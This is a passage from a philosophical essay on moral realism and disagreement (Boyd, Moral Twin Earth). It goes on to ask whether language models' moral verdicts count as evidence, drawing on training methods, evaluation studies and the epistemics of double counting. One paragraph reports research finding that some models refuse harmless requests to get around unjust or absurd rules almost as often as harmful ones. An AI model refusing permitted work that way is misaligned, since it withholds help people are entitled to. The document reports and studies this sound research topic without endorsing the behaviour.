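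Boyd says it would be no surprise if two moral traditions reached conclusions so far apart that nothing they now have in common could settle their disagreement. They may have started with different parts of the truth, lived through different social experiments and suffered different distortions. The question might still have an answer, which people could find later from within one tradition or from a broader one that draws on both. He thinks scientific realists should say the same about scientists from widely separated periods, who may study the same things without sharing the methods that would settle their differences.

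This makes Boyd's realism compatible with nearly any amount of disagreement between cultures, at least for now. The explanation would be more convincing if it also predicted which disagreements should shrink, and his theory does suggest an answer. Societies that learn the same things about human needs should come to agree more on questions that depend on those needs. A society that learned these things without changing its views would be evidence against the theory.

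### Questions with no answer

If goodness is a cluster like health, as Boyd thinks, some moral questions have no definite answer, and people could argue about them forever without either side being wrong about the facts. Boyd thinks this explains a few real hard disputes and many invented ones, but that most real ones are hard for the same reasons as disputes in social science.

Don Loeb, Folke Tersman and others have found a weakness in this explanation. The questions most likely to lack an answer are often not the ones people dispute most fiercely. Doctors, for example, don't argue over whether a patient with a weak heart is healthier than one with bad lungs, because they see that the question is a poor one and describe the two patients instead. If a moral question had no answer, we would expect competent people to notice this and stop holding confident opinions about it.

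Boyd's partial reply is that nearly all the major moral theories mistakenly try to define moral terms so precisely that they give an answer in almost every case. A utilitarian and a Kantian with complete theories will each find an answer to the trolley problem and will not notice that the question has no correct answer. This is a plausible account of disagreement among philosophers, but less so of disagreement about abortion, since few people got their opinions on it from a complete moral theory.

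The reply also reduces the value of intuitions as evidence. If there is no fact about whether the bystander may throw the switch, Thomson's judgement that he may throw it can't show that Foot's principle is false. This might not trouble Boyd, who remarks that many professional philosophers find their most convincing evidence against moral realism in invented cases over which intuitions sharply diverge, and that this evidence seems so strong because they tacitly treat intuitions as foundations. It is a bigger problem for Brink, because he wants to use verdicts on invented cases as data.

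### Boyd's external and internal arguments

In the addendum to his 1988 paper, Boyd separates two arguments from disagreement. In the *external argument*, the realist has to explain why people have held such different views, and her explanation has to cover all of them, including those that nobody takes seriously any more. She needs a theory of how people have been in contact with moral facts, and a theory of what led them into error. The replies about missing facts, self-interest and messy experiments contribute to the theory of error.

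The *internal argument* uses the realist's own standards of evidence. Suppose three equally good doctors examine a patient and reach three different diagnoses. Each can probably explain how the other two went wrong, but only by assuming that his own diagnosis is right. An onlooker should not be confident in any of the diagnoses, and the doctors should probably be less confident too. Similarly, a realist who explains other people's errors by assuming homeostatic consequentialism has to admit that competent philosophers reject that theory. By ordinary standards, this should make her less confident in the theory, and so in her explanation.

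Only theories that are plausible by the best current standards matter here, so the doctors can ignore a fourth person who blames the patient's horoscope.

Boyd's answer is that the realist doesn't have to choose one moral theory. For each plausible theory *T*, she can work out the account of contact, *C*, and the account of error, *E*, that would be best if *T* were true. She then asserts only the combination:

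*(if T₁, then C₁ and E₁) and (if T₂, then C₂ and E₂), and so on*

Boyd calls it *mutual conditional ratification* when the different accounts agree about enough particular cases and supporters of every theory can accept the combination by their shared standards of evidence. He thinks mature sciences are like this.

Slavery may be an example in ethics. A utilitarian condemns it because it caused suffering, a Kantian because it used people as mere tools, and a virtue ethicist because it was cruel and unjust. But they can all agree that its defenders had false beliefs about the people they enslaved, that money made those beliefs attractive, and that listening to enslaved people was a good way to find out the truth. The realist can use this shared account of the error without deciding which theory is right.

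In the diagnosis example, the three doctors might disagree about the disease but agree that the patient has a fever, that the first blood test was contaminated and that a scan would help. An onlooker would then have good reason to think the doctors are investigating something real.

Boyd claims that the plausible moral theories agree in this way to a very good first approximation. He adds that people's disagreements about real cases, and even about which general theory is right, mostly stem from non-moral matters. For the few exceptions, he thinks all the plausible theories can accept either that the question has no answer or that people's methods or theories are still inadequate. The addendum summarises a longer work, *Realism and the Moral Sciences*, and states these claims without going through the theories one by one.

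The surgeon is a difficult case for Boyd. A strict utilitarian and a Kantian can agree about every fact, including that nobody will ever find out, and still disagree about whether the surgeon may operate. Boyd could say that the question has no answer, but very few people would believe that. Or he could say that one of them is using an inadequate theory. That is probably true, but they will not agree about whose theory is inadequate.

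The argument also depends heavily on what counts as "plausible by the best current standards". The theories that pass come mostly from philosophers who have read the same books and live in similar societies. The priests' theory of rank would not pass, and the priests would say the same about our theories. Boyd can reply that chemists don't consult alchemists about current standards either. But chemists can show an alchemist what their methods achieve, and Lenman's thought experiment about Aristotle suggests this is harder in ethics.

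Sarah McGrath developed the internal worry in terms of knowledge. She argued in 2008 that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. This threatens many people's beliefs about capital punishment and eating meat, but not the belief that pain is bad, because very few people deny that and McGrath does not count those few as equals. Many capable philosophers reject McGrath's principle, so by its own standard nobody seems to know that it is true.

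Disagreement could still cast doubt on beliefs that everybody shares, if it results from a flaw in how people form moral beliefs. If half the clocks from one factory show different times, agreement among the rest is not enough reason to trust them. Similarly, if people using the same method easily reach opposite conclusions about honour or punishment, the method may be unreliable even where they all agree.

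The analogy depends on whether the people who disagree use the same method. Boyd can say that the priests and their critics use different methods, because human needs influence only the critics' beliefs. This is harder for Brink to say if the priests are calm, informed and reflective.

Arguments from disagreement may also prove too much. Philosophers disagree about free will, causation and numbers, and Shafer-Landau finds it implausible that there are no facts about any of these subjects. Philosophers also disagree about moral realism, so anyone who rejects it because people disagree about morality risks undermining their own conclusion. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch argues that moral disagreement does not undermine moral realism. Critics of realism can avoid this difficulty by combining disagreement with other considerations, such as evolutionary explanations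 of moral belief.

### Moral Twin Earth

So far both sides have assumed that people who disagree about what is good are talking about the same thing. In 1952 the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined two groups who both use "good" to commend things but apply it to very different people and actions. If a word refers to whatever makes most of a speaker's statements true, "good" refers to a different property in each group. Under that theory, if one group says that revenge is good and the other says that it isn't, they may both be right, even though they seem to disagree.

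Boyd's theory of reference seems to solve this problem. On his theory, a word refers to the property that regulates its use, so two groups who apply "good" very differently can still be talking about the same property, just as chemists with different theories of acids can both be talking about acids.

In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons changed the example to fit Boyd's theory. People on an imaginary planet, Moral Twin Earth, use moral words to praise and blame and to decide what to do, as we do, but different properties regulate their use of those words. They suppose that people's use of "right" on Earth responds over time to whether acts produce the most happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it responds to whether acts obey certain rules, whatever the consequences.

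If Boyd is correct, "right" refers to one property when we use it and another when these people do. Suppose we met them and said that it is right to break a promise in order to save ten people from misery, and they replied that it is not. On Boyd's theory, we would not be contradicting each other, just as two people don't when one says that a bank is a good place for money and the other, meaning a riverbank, says that it is a good place for fishing. Horgan and Timmons think that this is plainly the wrong result, and that we would have a real moral disagreement. The same example works with "good".

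Boyd could question the set-up. He requires speakers to have enough contact with a property to learn about it, so Horgan and Timmons need to explain how people on Moral Twin Earth learn about their rule-based property and correct their mistakes. If those people are like us, their needs would presumably influence what they say about how to live, and the two words might have more in common than the story allows. But Boyd can't rule out every version of the story, because he thinks that what regulates a community's moral words is an empirical matter.

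He could instead accept the result and explain why it seems wrong. Perhaps the two groups disagree about which property people *should* use the word "right" for. But if "should" also refers to different things on the two planets, the same problem arises again. Or perhaps the two groups have conflicting desires, one for breaking the promise and the other for keeping it. Realists can agree that moral disagreements usually involve such conflicts. But if they explained this disagreement that way, they would be explaining it as their opponents explain all moral disagreements, without using moral facts.

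Other realists have tried new theories of reference. Some say that the meaning of "right" depends on its role in deciding what to do, which is the same on both planets. Others say that certain properties are naturally easier to refer to, so both groups refer to the same one. A theory that worked only for moral words would look like a way to avoid the objection, and it would not explain "good" in the same way as "water" and "gold", as Boyd had hoped to do. Dogramaci (2021) argues that, on some of the most influential theories of what determines the content of people's thoughts, the premise that people disagree morally cannot support scepticism.

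Moral Twin Earth also makes it harder to use Mackie's argument against Boyd. That argument works only if people who disagree about morality really contradict one another. If different properties regulate the moral words of southerners and northerners, then on Boyd's theory both may be right about honour, and their dispute is no evidence that either has failed to detect anything. Boyd would not welcome this defence, because he wanted to show that they are all talking about one property. He described how realism might fail if two stable ways of life each supported a separate morality, which is close to Moral Twin Earth with both communities on the same planet.

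## Where a language model's moral judgements come from

A *language model* is an AI system that developers train to predict text. The northerner and the southerner who disagree about a punch can both watch the fight, but a language model gets its information about fights almost entirely from what people have written. Anyone can still describe a fight to a current model, ask who was in the wrong, and get a fluent answer with reasons. Whether that answer is evidence about right and wrong depends on what caused it.

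### From a locked door to a verdict

Suppose the staff of a care home lock a confused old man in his room every night to stop him wandering. His daughter finds out, is horrified, and describes it on an internet forum, where dozens of people reply. Years later, developers train a model on text that includes the forum, and a user asks the model whether a care home may lock residents in at night.

The daughter's horror is evidence of her father's fear if his fear caused it. But she may have missed other things, such as the night he walked on to a main road, and her reaction also reflects what she already believed about nurses and families.

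More is lost when she writes. She can report that he banged on the door, but she probably can't describe everything in his face that upset her, and she may exaggerate to get help. Her father writes nothing, and neither do the night staff, who might have told a different story.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) describes the usual stages of training. In *pre-training*, the model learns from an enormous body of text by predicting what comes next. This preserves patterns in how people describe and judge cases like the old man's, including patterns that no single reader could notice. Pre-training does little to separate eyewitness accounts from other writing, because the daughter's account, a scene in a novel and a stranger's joke are all text to predict. The model may also combine a nurse's remark about falls with a fire officer's remark about locked doors to produce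 an argument that neither of them wrote.

Developers then train the model on a smaller collection of questions with good answers. After that, they often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rank several answers to the same question, a second program learns to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the model so that its answers score well with that program. This stage adds the opinions of the raters and of whoever wrote their instructions, and can add their weaknesses too. The philosopher Lazar notes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that length and style often sway people who compare answers.

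Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses written principles. In its method, *constitutional AI*, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to a "constitution" that people wrote. The constitution adds its writers' moral views, but the model applies it using what it learned from other people's text.

The old man's fear can influence the final verdict only through people who wrote about it or rated answers about it. If his fear is part of what makes it wrong to lock him in, then on Sturgeon's view the wrongness could help explain the verdict, though the causal chain is much longer than the one between the burning cat and someone who sees it.

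Training corrects a model when it predicts the wrong word, when raters dislike its answer, or when the answer conflicts with the constitution. None of these corrections requires anyone to check how a practice affects people. If nearly everyone who wrote about care homes approved of locking residents in their rooms, and the raters agreed, training would penalise a model for condemning the practice even if the residents were miserable.

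### What models recover about the senses

Researchers can compare a model's output about colours and sounds with the reports of people who can see and hear, but they have no agreed list of moral facts to check its moral judgements against.

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked three OpenAI models to rate how similar pairs of colours, notes or flavours are. They described each colour by its hex code, a label such as #FF0000 that specifies how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit. Each question included three examples of human ratings. They calculated the correlation between the models' ratings and people's. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

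| What the models compared | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

Marjieh and colleagues mapped colours so that those GPT-4 rated as similar sat close together, and the result was the colour wheel. GPT-3's ratings of musical notes, mapped the same way, formed a spiral that completes one turn every octave. The models could not have memorised the human ratings of pitch and consonants, because the researchers had only just collected them.

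The colour result is a little less surprising than it looks, because a hex code is already a measurement of light. GPT-4 had also trained on images, but its improvement over the older models was no greater for colour than for pitch.

GPT-4 did less well at naming colours. When it chose among 15 names for each of 330 colours, its agreement with English speakers was 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. People in a separate laboratory study scored about 0.73 to 0.75. GPT-4 usually called 46 of the colours "turquoise", while people usually called only 15 of them that. In Russian, which has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, GPT-4 divided the same hex codes roughly as Russian speakers do. It had learned each community's conventions as well as facts about light. A model that reproduces a community's moral categories may also have learned conventions, and in ethics it is much harder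 to tell conventions from facts.

Text carries some kinds of information better than others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four models rated about 4,400 words. It tested whether a model's ratings resembled a person's as closely as one person's resemble another's. For qualities such as how exciting or how easy to imagine something is, the models met this standard in 16 of 28 comparisons. They met it in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movements of the body, and all six of these sensory and movement results came from GPT-4. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary by Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), points out that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had been trained on images as well as text, while the other two models had been trained only on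 text.

One of the easiest qualities to recover was whether a word stands for something good or bad. The study's earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported correlations above 0.90 with people's ratings of this quality. For how much people experience a thing by using their feet or legs, the correlations were 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. People's writing evidently contains plenty of information about what they approve of, and less about how it feels to move their feet and legs.

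Developers can close much of the remaining gap without giving a model any new senses. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, GPT-4o-mini, on people's ratings of their experience of things through the senses and movement. The correlation between the model's pattern of similarities among English words and the human pattern rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on ratings by Dutch speakers raised it to 0.577. Because the training added only more human reports of experience, a close match with human judgement is not evidence that a model has the access to the world on which people based that judgement.

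These studies show that text can carry a lot of what people have detected, but they can't show that people have detected anything in ethics. We know that light causes people's reports of colour, so a model that learns from those reports inherits some of their accuracy. A model trained on astrologers' writings might recover the relations among the star signs just as well, even though the astrologers hadn't detected anything.

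### Good answers about right and wrong

In an early test, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed American adults ten pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one explanation in each pair, and the researchers selected the other from the best answers by a class of 68 philosophy undergraduates. Participants, who did not yet know that a computer was involved, rated GPT-4's explanations as better on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. Developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, so we would expect this result whether or not GPT-4's moral views were correct.

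Lazar's laboratory has tested more recent models. In one study, models picked out the morally relevant features of 1,000 written cases, and irrelevant details hardly affected their choices. According to Lazar, models do this better than people, including philosophers. In another study, models wrote marking guides for answers to moral dilemmas, and scored up to 89% when researchers compared their guides with experts' guides. Lazar tests whether a response is well reasoned and within the range that people would find acceptable, without assuming that the dilemmas have objectively right answers.

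He also points out that anyone who describes a real situation in fewer than 500 words has already noticed most of what matters. For example, a user who writes that staff lock a confused man in his room has selected the lock and the confusion from everything else happening in the care home. His laboratory has begun to test models on video clips, but he does not yet draw firm conclusions from that work.

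Models may also reach the same verdicts as people in a different way. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into categories and compared them with people's answers. The models gave far more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings and other inner states much less. No model's correlation with people was above 0.37, whereas two groups of people would have a correlation of about 0.97. The people had responded to German words and the models to English translations, which may have widened the gap. But in a second experiment with different materials, the correlation was still only 0.33 for the best models, compared with 0.91 for people.

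The gap was much smaller when the researchers asked for ratings on named qualities, including morality. The best model then reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people. The models had much of the relevant information but did not bring it up in the way people do. The study did not test whole situations, but if the same is true of them, a model might condemn the locked door when asked about it, yet draw up the care home's night rota without mentioning the door.

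In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) complain that most tests of models' moral abilities score only the final verdict. Such tests can't distinguish sound reasoning from a pattern that happens to give the right answer. When they scored the reasoning of openly available models, the results varied widely. The models were particularly weak at abductive reasoning, which means looking for the hypothesis that best explains the facts.

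*Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a pattern. A model that has learned to react to violent words may reject a call to shoot immigrants but accept a suggestion to donate a boat so that they can go home, although both express the same hostility. Chen and colleagues tried to correct this by training models to work out what a remark implies, what would follow from it and which moral values are at stake. They report better results on several kinds of task, but they trained only small models, using explanations written by another language model.

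### Departures from human opinion

A model that only repeated what people think could still disagree with them, because it could repeat their views inaccurately. Disagreement alone therefore does not show a realist that the model has detected something that people had missed.

Training can produce such differences. Lazar and two colleagues asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or made by someone with no authority to make them, in cases where helping would have harmed nobody. They also included requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while xAI's Grok helped with many of both. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. Lazar thinks the excessive refusals come from the later stages of training, and he particularly blames OpenAI's written instructions for its models. His team has not yet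 measured how often people would help with the same requests. Still, if he is right about the cause, a model can be stricter than most people about rules without having learned anything new about authority.

Models also differ from people in similar ways. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people. The companies build similar systems from overlapping text, which is a simpler explanation for the resemblance than independent confirmation.

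Coherence is not a sign of insight either. Lazar's laboratory asked models to choose between pairs of statements while gradually increasing the feature that made one of them attractive. A model with coherent preferences should choose that statement more and more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, while a model that had only been pre-trained scored 10%. Lazar suspects, but has not yet tested, that pre-training leaves a model with a mixture of many people's outlooks, and that later training brings out one character, whose preferences are coherent mainly on subjects close to that training. If he is right, the consistency that a coherentist admires in a model's moral outlook comes from its developers.

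### Listener, opinion poll or trained judge

We could think of a model as learning from *testimony*, by accepting what people say. A woman blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red because sighted people told her. Similarly, if the daughter and others like her were right about locked doors, a model could pass on what they knew. But a good listener considers who is speaking and whether they saw what they describe. A model can learn to use clues about this in the text, but developers rarely label which writers were eyewitnesses.

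We could also treat a model as an instrument that registers human opinion, like a poll. A poll that finds 70% of people against locked doors is accurate if 70% of people are against them, whether or not those people are right. This description fits how closely models and people agree on which words stand for good things. But the model's sample is skewed, because people who write a lot influence it more than people who don't. Developers then adjust the results with the help of raters and written principles.

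The most flattering description of a language model is that it has trained judgement in Boyd's sense. It can judge a new case without deriving its verdict from stated premises, and nobody can list everything that influenced the verdict. It has also been trained on far more moral theory and worked examples than any person has studied.

But Boyd said that scientists acquire their judgement partly through practical work. An experienced carer has sat with frightened residents at night, tried leaving doors open and seen who fell. A model has only records of such work, in care plans, inspection reports and memoirs. These leave out whatever the carer has learned but can't put into words. The finding that models match people least well on bodily movement is consistent with this, though rating how much you use your legs is very different from nursing.

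A model's lack of practical experience doesn't make its judgement worthless, because records have some advantages over practice. A carer may work in five care homes in her life, whereas a model can draw on reports from thousands, including some where residents died in fires behind locked doors. Similarly, a historian who has never treated a patient may understand the harm done by bloodletting better than an eighteenth-century doctor did.

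The more serious difficulty is that a chemist's practice includes experiments that correct mistaken hunches, whereas a model trained on ratings of its moral answers learns what the raters will accept. Training a model to write computer programs is closer to the chemist's practice, because developers can run the programs and reward those that work.

### Whether a model's "good" means what ours does

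A model's sentences might also not be about goodness at all. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants whose trails in the sand happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student called Luke sends a friend the same sentence. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, since Gödel proved this, but the ants have said nothing about anyone.

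Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong. When he uses the name, he still refers to Peano because he belongs to a *speech community*, a group of people whose use of the name goes back to the man. People who can't tell an elm from a beech can also talk about elms, because they rely on others who know the difference.

Critics argue that a model can't refer to anything because it learns only from strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have histories that connect them to the world, as the sentence Luke read did. They think the important question is whether a model belongs to our speech community, and they leave it open. If a speaker must intend to use a word as others do, they say, we should not demand a more sophisticated intention from a model than from a child.

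In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) think that models lack the intentions needed to give their words meaning. If a woman says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention settles whether she means the animal or the sports equipment, and they argue that nothing settles it without such an intention. "Good" seems ambiguous too, since a good lie need not be morally good. A user's question about the care home might settle which sense applies by making the subject clear. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend their argument to every word, because they think a speaker's intentions also determine which language's conventions apply.

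They accept that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's output. A thermometer doesn't intend anything either, but its readings are evidence because temperature affects them. A realist can therefore leave the dispute about meaning unresolved and ask whether moral facts affect a model's verdicts.

On Boyd's theory, a word refers to the property that regulates its use. If human needs regulate our use of "good", they also regulate a model's use, because the model learns the word from our writing. Later training could weaken that link. Suppose a company trained its model to call an act wrong whenever the act might embarrass the company. If a word's history fixes what it refers to, the model's "wrong" would still refer to wrongness, and many of its verdicts would be false. On Boyd's theory, enough of this training might change what the word refers to, and the model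 would then be like a speaker from Moral Twin Earth.

Mandelkern and Linzen also accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave it unclear what some of its words refer to. Even when the reference is clear, it doesn't show that the speaker's beliefs about the thing are true. Luke could refer to Peano when the only thing he had learned about him was false.

### Reflective equilibrium as a way to train models

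*Alignment* is the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. Brophy proposes that developers use wide reflective equilibrium for this. He thinks they already do something similar without calling it that. They collect people's judgements about particular answers, write general principles, test the model on difficult cases, and adjust it again.

Brophy thinks the main difference is that constitutional AI adjusts in only one direction. The model revises its answers to fit the constitution, but the constitution stays the same. He compares this with a supreme court that can reinterpret a text but can't amend it. He wants developers to be able to give up a principle that conflicts with a firm judgement about a case, as Thomson gave up Foot's principle.

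Daniels also requires moral principles to have independent support from background theories. Suppose a constitution tells a model to put residents' safety first, and psychologists find that locking confused residents in at night makes them more frightened and more likely to hurt themselves. Developers who changed the principle for that reason would have that support. The new information would come from the psychologists' study of the residents, and the model would receive it afterwards.

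Brophy claims that his proposal would make alignment easier to justify, and he acknowledges that models may lack consciousness and real understanding. The proposal does not by itself answer the isolation objection. The priests of the caste society could train a model on their scriptures, hire elderly priests to rank its answers, and revise its constitution whenever it conflicted with a firm judgement. If a labourer asked whether he could use the priests' well, the model would answer no and give reasons. The priests would have reason to change that answer only if something besides their own judgements could count against it, such as evidence of what thirst was doing to the labourers.

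## Double counting when AI judgements derive from human ones

*Double counting* is the mistake of treating a report derived from earlier evidence as further evidence. When the labourer asked the priests' model about the well, it gave the same answer as the priests, that he must not use it. He would be double counting if he treated the priests and the model as two authorities that agree, because the priests trained the model to give their answer, and it would have given that answer whether or not the rule was just.

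The mistake is easier to make outside the caste society. A woman who is unsure whether care homes may lock residents in at night reads that most people oppose it. She then asks a language model, gets the same answer, and becomes more confident. Whether she should be more confident depends on how the model's answer is related to the opinions she has already counted.

### When a second opinion adds support

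In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone who knows little about a subject should choose between experts who disagree. He objected to simply siding with the larger group, because a guru may have followers who believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more about the subject from hearing his followers, however many there are.

Goldman explained this with likelihood ratios. The ratio for two reports together is the ratio for the first, multiplied by a ratio for the second that takes the first into account:

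*combined ratio = ratio of first report × (chance the second person agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance the second person agrees if it is false)*

Both chances in the brackets are calculated given that the first person has already made her report. A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the guru's view is true or false, so his ratio is 1. A follower who repeats the view only 80% of the time also has a ratio of 1, and so adds no evidence, if he is equally likely to repeat it when it is true and when it is false.

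A second opinion adds support for a claim only if, given the first opinion, it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. This is Huemer's condition of evidential independence. Goldman described two ways to meet it. Two people may reach the same opinion by separate routes, like witnesses who saw an accident from different windows. Or the second person may listen to the first person's reasons, think of objections the first never considered, and find that those objections fail. The second person still relies on the first, but would have been less likely to agree if the first had been wrong.

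Suppose the woman starts with even odds that locking residents in is wrong, and human opinion favours that claim with a likelihood ratio of 3. Her odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. If the model simply mirrors human opinion, its judgement should leave that probability unchanged. But if she counts it as independent evidence with the same ratio, her odds rise to 9 to 1 (3 × 3), a probability of 0.90.

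The model might do slightly better than just repeating human opinion. If it endorses the human view with probability 0.9 when that view is true and 0.8 when it is false, its likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The odds then rise from 3 to 1 to 3.375 to 1, a probability of about 0.77. The table compares some possibilities, all starting from the 0.75 that human opinion supports by itself.

| The model | Agrees if the human view is true | Agrees if it is false | Probability after it agrees | Probability after it disagrees |
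|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | never disagrees |
| Copy with random slips | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Catches a few human mistakes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Separate witness with a ratio of 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

A model that catches a few human mistakes is much more informative when it disagrees with people than when it agrees. But it is hard to tell such a model from one that makes random slips, because both agree with people about nine times in ten. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the disagreements tend to fall where people are wrong.

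### Dependent people who judge for themselves

Some philosophers think Goldman dismissed dependent opinions too quickly. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but denies that opinions must be independent to count. He also argues that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that people can depend on someone else's opinion and still add to the evidence for it.

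Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains her objection with a story about cheating in a logic exam. Anna, Beth and Chad are equally good at logic. You see that Beth's and Chad's answers agree with each other but not with Anna's. Then you learn that Chad copied from Beth, so it now seems to be one against one.

Lackey replies that we need to know how Chad copied. If he checked Beth's answer before accepting it, the answer is more likely to be right than an unchecked one. If he didn't check the answer but did consider whether Beth was good at logic, his decision to copy is some evidence that she is. In both cases his dependence is *autonomous*, meaning that he exercised judgement in relying on her. If he copied blindly, Lackey agrees that he adds nothing, but she blames this on his irrationality rather than his dependence.

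Her examples refute the simple rule that a belief taken from someone else never counts. A belief can causally depend on another person's and still be independent evidence. The examples are compatible with the rule about probabilities, because Chad is less likely to copy a wrong answer than a right one if he checks it, or if he copies only from people he has good reason to trust.

However, judging carefully isn't always enough. Barnett imagines that Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people use its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and everyone has equally good reason to trust their own. Dawn says a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. If nobody ever misapplies either method, you should think the two answers equally likely. Each of the millions is as rational as Dawn, but once you have heard one of them, you can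 predict what the rest will say. In Barnett's view, when you can predict with certainty that people will agree, their shared belief is only as much evidence as one person's.

### Does a model check, or copy?

Lackey's objection suggests asking whether a model resembles the Chad who checks Beth's answer or the one who copies blindly.

A model can check some of the factual claims behind people's moral opinions. Suppose people oppose locked doors mainly because they think residents often die in fires behind them. The model may have learned from fire officers' reports that this hardly ever happens. If it took those reports into account, it would be less likely to agree with people when they had the facts wrong, so its agreement would add a little support. But the woman also wants to know how much freedom matters compared with safety, and on that question the model has mostly other human opinions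 to check human opinions against.

A model also has trouble finding out whose moral opinions to trust. Goldman thought that a novice's best evidence about experts may be their record. In 2000, hardly anyone could tell whether an astronomer was right that there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking up. Someone who has often seen astronomers succeed can trust them about eclipses that haven't happened yet. A model can learn from written records which forecasters were right, but there will never be a day when everyone can simply see that locking residents in was wrong. The model may therefore learn which moral writers people admire rather than which ones were correct.

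Developers could test whether a model checks human judgements or only copies them by training it on the writings of a society that kept slaves. The collection might contain thousands of sermons defending slavery and a few memoirs by people who had escaped. A model that defended slavery because most of the writers did would be copying. If it became less favourable to slavery because the memoirs contradicted the sermons' claims about what enslaved people could do, it would have done some checking. A model trained on today's writing, in which nearly everyone condemns slavery, would condemn it whether it copied or checked, so its condemnation wouldn't show which it had done.

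A model's reasons are not enough to show that it checked anything, because it may have learned a verdict and a respectable argument for it separately. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral abilities of language models and found none that investigated whether the models' justifications were the real basis of their verdicts.

Even a model that checks an argument may resemble one of Barnett's millions. If several companies train similar systems on similar text, their models might all examine the argument carefully and still miss the same objection. Someone who had consulted one model would then learn little from consulting the others.

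### What the listener has already counted

Whether an opinion is independent also depends on what the listener already knows. Suppose the woman had asked the model before she knew what anyone else thought. If we assume again that the model is a perfect mirror of human opinion, and that human opinion has a ratio of 3, its answer would have taken her from 0.50 to 0.75. If she had then read that most people oppose locked doors, she should have stayed at 0.75, because she had already learned this from the model's answer.

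The same answer is therefore worth 3 to someone who has heard nobody's opinion and 1 to someone who knows the whole human record. Nearly everyone is in between. A night nurse may have heard many colleagues defend the locks but never spoken to a resident's family. She can learn about opinions she has not counted from a model trained on relatives' letters and forum posts. She could have learned the same from a good survey, but she doesn't have one.

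A model can be a poor guide to people's moral views, though. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures? (2025)* compared models' moral ratings with answers from people in many countries to the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. The models rated most topics as more acceptable than people did. Their ratings also varied less between cultures, and with the World Values Survey they didn't reproduce which topics varied most. A user who relied on such a model might think people agree on a view they actually dispute, and so give the human record more weight than it deserves.

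People can also double count without reading any surveys. The woman's intuition about locked doors comes partly from how her parents, teachers and neighbours talked about freedom and old age. If a model learned from similar people, its agreement with her may show only that similar influences shaped both. Agreement from a model that learned from people in a very different culture would surprise her more, and it would be better evidence if that culture had reached its view independently.

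Writing based on models' answers makes the sources harder to separate. A columnist might ask a model about care homes and publish its answer as her own opinion, and developers might train the next model on her column. Someone who consulted the column and the new model would seem to have two sources, though both partly repeat what the first model had learned. Goldman similarly pointed out that hearing a rumour from a fourth person doesn't make it more credible if all four accepted it uncritically from the same source.

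### A thousand opinions worth ten

How much weight many people's judgements carry together depends on whether their errors are related. This matters for language models because a model learns from the writing of an enormous number of people, and it may seem that its verdict should carry as much weight as all of theirs.

Suppose 1,000 people estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much a locked door harms a confused resident. Some of each person's error is her own, perhaps because she was tired or thinking of an unusual case. The rest is shared, perhaps because everyone read the same misleading newspaper story. When we average the estimates, the individual errors tend to cancel out, but the shared error remains.

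Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors. If everyone is equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated, *r* is also the fraction of the *variance*, a standard measure of how widely errors spread, that comes from the shared error. The average of *n* estimates then has this variance, as a fraction of one person's:

*r + (1 − r)/n*

With independent people, the fraction would be 1/*n*. We can therefore ask how many independent people would give an equally accurate average. The answer is the *effective number*:

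*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

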